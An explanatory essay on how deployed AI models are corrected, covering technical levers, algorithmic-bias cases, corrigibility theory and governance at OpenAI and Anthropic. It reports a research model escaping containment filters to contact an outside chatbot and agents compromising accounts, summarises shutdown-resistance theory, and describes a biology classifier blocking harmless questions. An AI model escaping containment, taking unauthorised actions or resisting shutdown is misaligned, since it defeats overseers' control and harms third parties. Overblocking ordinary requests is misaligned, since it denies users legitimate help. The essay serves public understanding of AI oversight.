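# Private control over correcting AI models and public control over correcting institutions

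## How a deployed model is changed, reverted or withdrawn

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude runs on servers, and whoever runs those servers can change what it does. The company that trained the model can rewrite its instructions, block some of its answers, restore an earlier version or switch it off, sometimes within hours. Courts, legislatures and public agencies change much more slowly, but many people share the power to change them. A model may therefore be easy for its owner to correct, but it is unclear whether everyone else can get it corrected.

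A *correction lever* is any means of changing or stopping a model in public use. *Technical correctability* is how quickly, cheaply and reliably whoever controls a model can change what it does. *Social correctability* is how reliably the people affected by a model can get a harmful behaviour changed, regardless of who controls the model. Technical correctability describes the controller's tools and doesn't determine whether the controller will use them when someone else is suffering the harm. If a company could revert a model in an afternoon, but nobody outside could persuade or compel it to, the model would have high technical correctability and very little social correctability.

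Control of a deployed model is often split between companies. The *developer* trains the model and holds the original copy. A *host*, such as a cloud provider, serves the model to customers and may also be its developer. For example, Anthropic develops and hosts the Claude models, and Amazon also hosts them on its Bedrock platform.

### The parts of a deployed service

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine the strength of each connection in its neural network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts. In the second, post-training,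 developers show the model worked examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, alternating this with tests until the model behaves as they want. Post-training needs less computing than pre-training but a great deal of human labour.

A deployed product includes more than a model's weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content checks, web access and links to other software. Most of the quick ways to change such a system alter the parts around the models.

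One layer of it is the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's own apps put one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. Another layer is *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier around Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, detects a risky biology request, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a classifier block, as distinct from a refusal, in which the main model itself declines to answer.

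Some services also have a *router*, which picks a model for each request. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one for harder problems.

People use a deployed model through an app or through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may be little more than an interface to another company's model. The two channels can behave differently. Anthropic's edits to its system prompt affect its apps but not the API. After a classifier block, the apps switch to a weaker model by default, but API customers have to set up that switch themselves.

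A *snapshot* is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. The alias "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT's paid plans. In a *Changelog* entry of 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported a new snapshot behind this alias and promised regular updates. Software that calls the alias starts using the new snapshot when OpenAI makes the switch.

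### The levers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an early list of what a developer can do after releasing a model. The list consists mostly of restrictions on users, rate of use, capabilities and purposes, and ends with shutdown. Prompt edits, rollbacks and retraining also belong on the list, since companies use them in ordinary maintenance too. The order below runs roughly from fast and mild to slow or drastic, though a company can withdraw a model faster than it can retrain one.

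Editing the system prompt changes the model's instructions but not its weights. The company doesn't need to retrain the model, so most of the delay comes from testing the new wording, which could take minutes or days. The edit costs little and rarely breaks other companies' software, because business customers on the API write their own prompts. But it gives the company only weak control, because the model can still do whatever it could do before, and a user who finds the right phrasing may get it to.

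Filters are stronger, because they act whether or not the main model cooperates. They can be imposed quickly but take longer to get right, as Fable 5 showed. Anthropic released it with almost every biology question blocked. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter described triggering a downgrade by asking "What is protein?"; the same question got a normal answer within days. Researchers also complained about a filter on requests about building advanced AI models, and within days of the release Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make those downgrades visible to users that same week.

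Revising the biology filter took much longer. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Biology-related downgrades fell by about 85% in the company's tests, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Until the August update, many people with harmless questions got the weaker model. If an API customer has not configured a fallback, its software receives a refusal instead of an answer.

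A developer can also restrict who may use a model, or for what, without changing the model itself. It can ban an account, cap the number of prompts per hour, cut the model off from the web, or reserve some functions for approved customers. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 records two tiers of access for approved cybersecurity defenders. These are configuration changes, so they can take effect almost at once. The difficulty is knowing who the users are, because a developer can fairly easily identify its paying customers but not the people who use those customers' products. Restrictions can also break existing uses of the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a developer reduces the amount of text a model can take in, every prompt over the new limit stops working.

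Changing the router has a similar effect on a larger scale. In December 2025, OpenAI removed it for free users and those on the cheapest subscription and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. This changed the service for hundreds of millions of people without OpenAI having to change any model's weights.

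A *rollback* replaces the served version of a model with an earlier one. It can be quick if the company has kept the old version in working order. OpenAI took about 24 hours to reverse an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A rollback also removes any improvements made in the newer version.

Restoring a model's earlier weights may not be enough. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what else a full recovery may need: the earlier configuration, compatible memory, the right versions of connected tools, and the settings that direct traffic between models. This matters most for agents, AI systems that act through other software. Someone has to separately undo any changes an agent has made to outside systems, and some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. The older version may also have the same fault. In a scenario invented by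 O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and its developer refuses to restore any earlier model until tests show whether it would do the same.

Retraining changes the model's weights. A developer will nearly always repeat some post-training and keep the existing pre-training, since building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. How long the repair takes depends on the fault. Anthropic spent several weeks on just a classifier, which suggests that working out what the behaviour should be and testing for it take the most time. The repair may also be shallow, because training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability, as O'Brien and colleagues note. Retraining can also introduce new faults or change behaviour that customers relied on. OpenAI's February 2026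 update to GPT-5.2 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, changed the tone of the model's answers but kept the same name.

*Withdrawal* ends access to a model because of a fault, a risk or an order. Technically, it can be the fastest option. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 over toxic posts, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022 over false statements. Both were so new that little other software depended on them. Withdrawing an established model does much more damage. Customers' products stop working, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries people could die. Withdrawal can range from taking the model off the market to destroying its weights, and only destroying the weights is irreversible.

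*Retirement* is the planned end of access to a model version, usually to free capacity for newer ones. The advance announcement is called *deprecation*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.5 as deprecated on 23 November 2026 and due to retire on 22 January 2027, after which requests to it will fail. The notice gives customers time to switch, but they still have to test a replacement and adapt their software. Retirement can be hard to distinguish from withdrawal, because OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons.

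Who can pull each lever varies a good deal:

| Lever | Developer | Host | Business customer | Individual user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | In its own apps | In apps it runs itself | In its own product | Can add instructions to own chats |
| Add a filter | Yes | Around models it serves | Around its own product | No |
| Restrict users or capabilities | Yes | On its own platform | For its own staff and customers | No |
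| Roll back | Yes | If it still has the earlier version | By naming an older snapshot still on offer | By choosing an older model still on offer |
| Retrain | Yes | Only with the weights and permission | A customised version, if the developer offers this | No |
| Withdraw | From servers it controls | From its own servers | From its own product | Can only stop using it |

Customers and users can control a deployed model only within limits that the developer or host sets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, company administrators can decide which models their staff see and subscribers can choose from a menu, but ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety. The limits can also tighten. OpenAI has been closing the service that let API customers train their own variants of its models, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new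 training jobs.

An appendix to *Deployment corrections* covers cloud providers, which can shut down a model on their own machines even when its developer has lost control of it. They cannot shut down copies of open weights running elsewhere. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls over models in use, looked for documented procedures to slow access, suspend a customer, deprecate a version and shut down the whole platform. Four vendors offered them, each only in part.

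A state cannot use any of these methods itself unless it runs the model on its own computers. Otherwise, it has to find the right developer or host and work through them. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a direct line between law enforcement and cloud providers for this purpose, but acknowledged that tracing an incident to its host would take forensic work.

### Deployment corrections as a process

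A company may have every means of changing, reverting or withdrawing a model and still respond badly if nobody has decided beforehand what would justify using them. O'Brien and colleagues set out a four-stage process borrowed from cybersecurity, where teams have long rehearsed how to respond to break-ins.

The first is preparation. The developer works out how its model could cause serious harm, sets thresholds for action, and assigns responsibilities. In one of their examples, the threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then hold an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers would keep the current model and everyone else would go back to the previous generation. Customers who cannot tolerate an interruption need a fallback agreed in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human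 staff. The contract should also give the developer the right to interrupt service.

The developer next monitors the deployed model by continuing to test it, watching its inputs and outputs, and following user complaints and press reports. Staff then have to separate real incidents from false alarms. If the alert thresholds are too low, the people on duty learn to ignore the alerts, and if the same thresholds trigger automatic responses, the company may withdraw a model unnecessarily.

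In the execution stage, the company alerts the authorities and other affected firms, judges the severity, and acts. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes the cause. Closing the account of the person designing the pathogen is containment. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed for that incident, but restricting access to the model may still prevent another while the company works on the model itself.

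Recovery and follow-up include deciding whether to restore service, since some models should be withdrawn permanently. Preferably, outside auditors test the repair before that decision is made. This stage also includes notifying customers, giving them refunds, and reviewing why nobody caught the problem earlier.

The scheme depends on the developer controlling access, so it does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. The developer must also be willing to act, and O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a company loses revenue and perhaps customers when it pulls a model, while a less careful competitor carries on. They expected developers to become more reluctant as more software came to depend on each model, so the quick withdrawals of Tay and Galactica are poor guides to what would happen now.

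*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, found that incident response was still fragmented and sometimes improvised, and called for joint exercises, standard playbooks and better tools for returning to a known safe version. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 media-reported incident entries and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories to an existing scheme of risk controls, including one for corrective and restrictive actions, such as limiting or disabling a system, and one for avoidance and denial. More than three-quarters of the classified entries included at least one of the added types of response. The data cover what organisations reportedly did or promised, and the researchers did not check whether anyone carried out a correction or whether it reduced the harm.

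## The argument that AI is easier to correct than an institution

The argument grew out of research on racial bias. In the New York Times column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compared two studies he had co-written. In the first, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them under distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names drew 50% more calls for interviews. The second, published in 2019, found that software widely used in American health care underestimated how ill Black patients were. Mullainathan thought the software's bias was much easier to correct than the hiring managers' bias.

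### The premises

The argument starts from how hard each bias was to find. The résumé study took months of covert work, with faxed applications and a set of voicemail numbers, before the researchers had anything to analyse. Finding the bias in the health software only required comparing its scores with patients' records. Mullainathan likened this to asking the program, hundreds of thousands of times, what it would do with a given patient.

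*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) developed the point into an argument about legal proof. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better. Nobody can rerun the interview with the applicant's sex changed. But an investigator can rerun a screening algorithm, which scores people for a job, a loan or bail, with one entry changed.

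They also argued that a fault in such an algorithm can come from only a few places. They separate the *screener*, which scores each applicant, from the *trainer*, the procedure that builds the screener out of past cases. People choose the outcome to predict, the data to supply and the way to run the training. After that, the screener follows mechanically. An appendix puts this as an equation, given here in simplified notation. Let D be the difference between two groups' averages. Let f be applicants' true productivity, g the measure that the designer uses in its place, h the ideal prediction of g from the data supplied, and t the score that the finished algorithm gives. Then:

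D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

D(f) is the real difference between the groups, which may itself come from worse schools or other disadvantages. The bracketed terms are the biases from the choice of outcome, the choice of data and the training, in that order. The terms cancel, so the equation holds for any screener. It shows an investigator where to look but doesn't give the values of the terms, and estimating D(f) requires a better measure of productivity than the designer's.

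The last premise is that bias is easier to correct in software, which developers can simply update, than in institutions. The résumé study found bias on average but didn't prove that any particular firm was at fault, and training people out of unconscious bias has a modest effect at best.

Mullainathan said all this required "proper regulation", a condition his headline leaves out. He said the United States lacked such regulation, and he wanted firms to store the data behind their algorithms and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise called for a duty to keep these materials and open them to examination. They warned that without safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported that Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, tweeted his approval of Mullainathan's column,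 while others held that AI had no place at all in some high-stakes decisions.

The argument also fits some systems better than others. Kleinberg and colleagues limited it to cases where the trainer, the screener and the training data are fixed and stored. They left out systems such as web search, where constant retraining may leave no record of what was running at a given moment. A chatbot is harder still to check, because developers train it for many purposes at once and its answers can't be compared with a single outcome like job performance. An investigator can send it thousands of test questions, but the results mean little if the provider switches to another version halfway through.

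### The health-care algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Science*, October 2019), reported the second of Mullainathan's two studies. It examined Impact Pro, software sold by the health-services company Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The software helped hospitals choose patients for programmes that offer extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The researchers used one large hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital's system automatically put forward anyone whose Impact Pro score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

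At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs, which its makers had chosen as a proxy for medical need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably partly because of poorer access to care and mistrust of doctors. Leaving race out of the data did not prevent the bias. An ordinary accuracy check would not have caught it either, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. In the equation above, the fault was in g. In a simulated selection without the bias, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

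They then trained three algorithms of their own on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients who scored highest on each.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
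| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though the algorithm became worse at finding the most expensive ones.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing this analysis. The company repeated it on national data for 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

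That figure comes from a test. Before the correction could help any patients, Optum had to agree to change its product, and hospitals had to adopt the new version. Obermeyer and colleagues described the product change only as a goal for a future round of development. Neither the researchers nor the patients could require either step.

UnitedHealth quickly came under pressure over the algorithm. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that New York's health and financial regulators had told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company answered that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do." According to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, Optum was by then working with the researchers to fix it. *Wyden, Booker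 Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, records that the two senators demanded answers from two federal agencies and five large health companies. In December, Mullainathan wrote that the manufacturer had built a prototype of the fix and that many health systems had accepted his team's free help in building replacements.

The fault persisted after all this. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) drew on work with dozens of organisations in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* and reported biased algorithms throughout the health-care system. In an April 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, Obermeyer still described a huge bias in many of the algorithms that choose patients for extra help. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee that the senators' letters had had a great impact,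 but that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He did not say whether Optum's was among them.

### From "can be fixed" to "will be fixed"

A fix that works in a test reaches the people who need it only if four conditions hold. Someone has to detect the fault. Someone must have the authority to change the system and a motive to use that authority. Outsiders must also be able to verify the change, because otherwise a company can announce a repair and only partly carry it out.

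Suppose an airline runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. One line of the system prompt instructs the model to offer vouchers for cancelled flights and to mention cash refunds only if the passenger asks. A consumer group has found the pattern by posing as passengers. The airline's web team could delete the line in a minute, and anyone could confirm the change by asking the chatbot again. But the airline has no motive to delete it, because every voucher saves the airline money, so the line stays even though removing it takes no technical skill.

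The first failure with Impact Pro was in detecting its bias. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer recalled that the algorithm had affected tens of millions of people a year without the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors or the patients noticing. A patient can't compare her score with those of equally sick strangers. Obermeyer and colleagues could make that comparison because they had the algorithm's inputs and outputs alongside patients' health records, which they called a rare opportunity. Most researchers have to study commercial algorithms from outside. Mullainathan's premise that algorithmic bias is easy to find therefore holds for people with access, which hardly anyone outside the companies had in 2019.

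Optum had the authority to choose which outcome the algorithm predicted. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions and could have compensated for the bias, but they barely did. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while picking the sickest at each score level would have given 26.9%. Public authority was patchy. New York's regulators could make a demand of UnitedHealth, but more than four years later Wyden (2024), in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, noted that the federal health department still did not oversee the use of such systems.

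Optum's cooperation is the best evidence in the optimists' favour. The company checked the finding on its own data and helped to look for a remedy, although the researchers cautioned that other developers might not do the same. Its customers had mixed motives, because care programmes exist partly to save money and an algorithm that predicts cost is the best at finding expensive patients. Public agencies face a simpler obstacle, which Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to procurement. A vendor can charge high prices to update a system it has installed, and agencies short of cash often don't pay. The old algorithm then keeps making predictions from data that no longer describe the people it scores. Obermeyer also addressed motive when he advised the Senate that Medicare and other public programmes should set clear criteria for the algorithms they will pay for.

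Verification was the weakest point. The 84% figure came from a joint test on the company's own data, and nobody could tell from it what scores a particular hospital was getting a year later. Companies may also offer reassurance that measures the wrong thing. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan, who led a review of 19 vendors of hiring software, told Fortune (2019) that vendors point to their customers' rising diversity numbers, but that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones. Obermeyer proposed testing each algorithm's predictions on an independent dataset, both overall and for protected groups. The tester would not need to see the code, so trade secrets would be safe. (He disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge.)

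### Whether institutions do any better

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that institutions fail the same four conditions, often for decades. Detecting a biased employer takes an undercover operation, and a court may still find the evidence insufficient. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia showed the US Supreme Court statistics on race and death sentences in the state. The court required proof of discrimination in his own case. Authority is also spread among thousands of managers, some of whom see nothing to correct. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an employer that sends its managers on bias training will struggle to tell whether the training worked.

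The health-care case also supports this reply. By 2019, researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. The algorithm reproduced that disparity in its scores. Optum and the researchers who studied the algorithm had a promising fix for the scores before the study was published, but the spending gap remained. Mullainathan told Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* that each biased algorithm should make people worry even more about human decision-making. On this view, withdrawing a biased algorithm can be a poor correction. In 2018 Amazon reportedly abandoned a recruiting tool that favoured men, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that returning to purely human hiring may just put the bias back where nobody can measure it.

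This is a good answer to anyone who compares a flawed algorithm with an ideal institution, but much weaker support for the claim that fixable software will get fixed. Hospitals, employers and agencies buy and run these algorithms, so correcting them depends on the same managers and budgets as before. Faults in software are easier to find, given access, and easier to repair, but nobody has a new reason to install the repair. Kleinberg and colleagues propose a legal duty to keep records and open them up, but a legislature would also have to pass it, and courts or regulators would have to enforce it.

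A prejudiced manager harms the applicants to one office, whereas one company's choice of which outcome to predict affected patients at hospitals across the country. Optum could help all of those patients with a single decision, or leave them all with the fault by refusing. Courts, elections and regulators give outsiders a formal way to demand a change in institutions, but a patient with a misleading score had to hope that a researcher would get the data and that the company would respond to the findings.

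### Corrigibility

Kleinberg and colleagues could take for granted that a screening algorithm has no hidden agenda and won't resist being changed. Researchers who think about more capable AI systems don't assume this. In a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues used the word *corrigible* for a system that does not resist correction by its operators. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are. As *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restate the requirements, the agent should:

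- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not press it itself or cause someone else to;
- make sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

These requirements are in tension. An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it once it is shut down, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If the designers compensate by making shutdown attractive, the agent may have a reason to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed the requirement about new agents, and left the problem wide open. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to serve a human's goals and is unsure what they are, but getting an AI to serve those goals is itself an unsolved problem. *Corrigibility Transformation*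 offers a method that works on any goal and meets the other four requirements, with an extension for new agents.

All of this concerns the relationship between a system and its operator. Carey and Everitt (2023) added that the system should keep a human informed enough to know when to ask for shutdown, and that shutting down should itself do no harm. Even this fuller definition doesn't specify who the human is or whom that person answers to. The airline can immediately change its chatbot's answers by editing the prompt, so the passengers' problem is with the airline and not with the chatbot's corrigibility.

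Social correctability still requires corrigibility, because if a model could resist its operators, the company could not correct it even if it were willing or a court ordered it to. But a corrigible model can be changed just as easily by an operator who ignores complaints or makes the model worse. Whether the people it harms can get it corrected therefore depends on who inside the company can order a correction and who can compel them to do so.

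## Who inside an AI company can order a correction

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot through that gap. The company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), nobody shut the run down by hand until two and a half hours later.

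In an emergency, the staff on duty are the first to decide whether to stop a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's rules for them. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company now also has for stopping jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also halts output if the system itself goes down. That deals with the failed shutdown, but the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide. The system also covers only research computing, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI could remove a model from ChatGPT.

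For a model in public use, product teams can handle routine changes to prompts and filters, while executives decide on releases. Safety staff can object but can be overruled. In April 2025, for example, colleagues overruled the doubts of OpenAI's Model Behavior team about an update to GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's chief executive, board and foundation

OpenAI's policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a delegate, decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

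Outsiders often can't tell which of these people made a particular decision. In late September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns raised by its researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh its greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Safety staff evidently had some influence over a flagship release, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) doesn't identify who made the final decision.

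Above the chief executive, the structure dates from October 2025. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed Delaware's and California's to accept its plan to restructure. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
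- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but may only observe meetings of the company's board.

On paper, the committee has the strongest safety power in either company. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays to a release. He wouldn't say whether it had ever halted one or required changes, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee is inactive or working quietly. The condition also explicitly mentions only halting a release. A demand for safeguards could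 presumably extend to withdrawing a model already in use, but the wording is unclear on this.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, but they did not gain the power to order changes to a model. They also left the Foundation supervising a company board made up largely of the Foundation's own directors. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two did not.

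A board's last resort is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors tried this in November 2023, saying that Sam Altman had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft had no vote in these decisions. It held about 27% of the new company after the restructuring, but it still can't appoint directors. Even so, directors who want to stop something profitable have to consider that investors and employees can take their money and skills elsewhere.

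### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

The Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed that number to grow into a majority of the board. The trustees have used this power several times, including to elect Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The Trust also receives notice of certain major corporate decisions.

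Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't order anyone to retrain, revert or withdraw a model. Trustees who wanted a model withdrawn would have to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them with people who would instruct the chief executive to do it. The Trust therefore has influence over who runs Anthropic in the long term, but little over how the company handles a fault that needs attention this week. As far as is publicly known, it has used its power only to make appointments.

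Stockholders can also limit the Trust. Under its original terms, a large enough supermajority of them can change its powers without the trustees' consent. This matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, as they have since November 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so someone harmed by a model cannot do so without owning shares in the company that made it. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

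### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. In July it disclosed that it had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes the suspension to new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. The same month, OpenAI's agents compromised accounts across four services in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company immediately paused research runs in which a model could execute code or reach the internet.

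In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that monitoring models added about 20% to the computing needed to run them.

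The pause after the escape of 20 September was broader. It covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools, and lasted until 1 October. OpenAI decided not to resume training the escaped model and planned a new run instead. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access.

Anthropic did not follow at first, arguing in August that its safeguards already prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training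 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei wrote "we recently decided" without naming the board, the Trust or anyone else.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though its forecasters thought this slightly too low. Anthropic would still make much of its usual progress during the six weeks, because its other research continues.

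They expected more from a second measure, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research into improving later ones. They estimated that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. These estimates cover only the timing of capabilities, so they don't show whether Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, which was one of the main reasons it gave for the delay.

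The pauses are good evidence that executives will give up time and money to deal with a danger during development. They are weaker evidence that executives will correct a released product, because none of the pauses involved withdrawing a model the public was already using.

### What outside evaluators can see, publish and stop

Both companies have also given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can, however, require them to remove confidential details.

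Those removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR used its right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, so readers know that the conclusions rest partly on evidence they can't check.

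OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors, each with an agreed task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a further test of its monitoring |
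| Transluce | How well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

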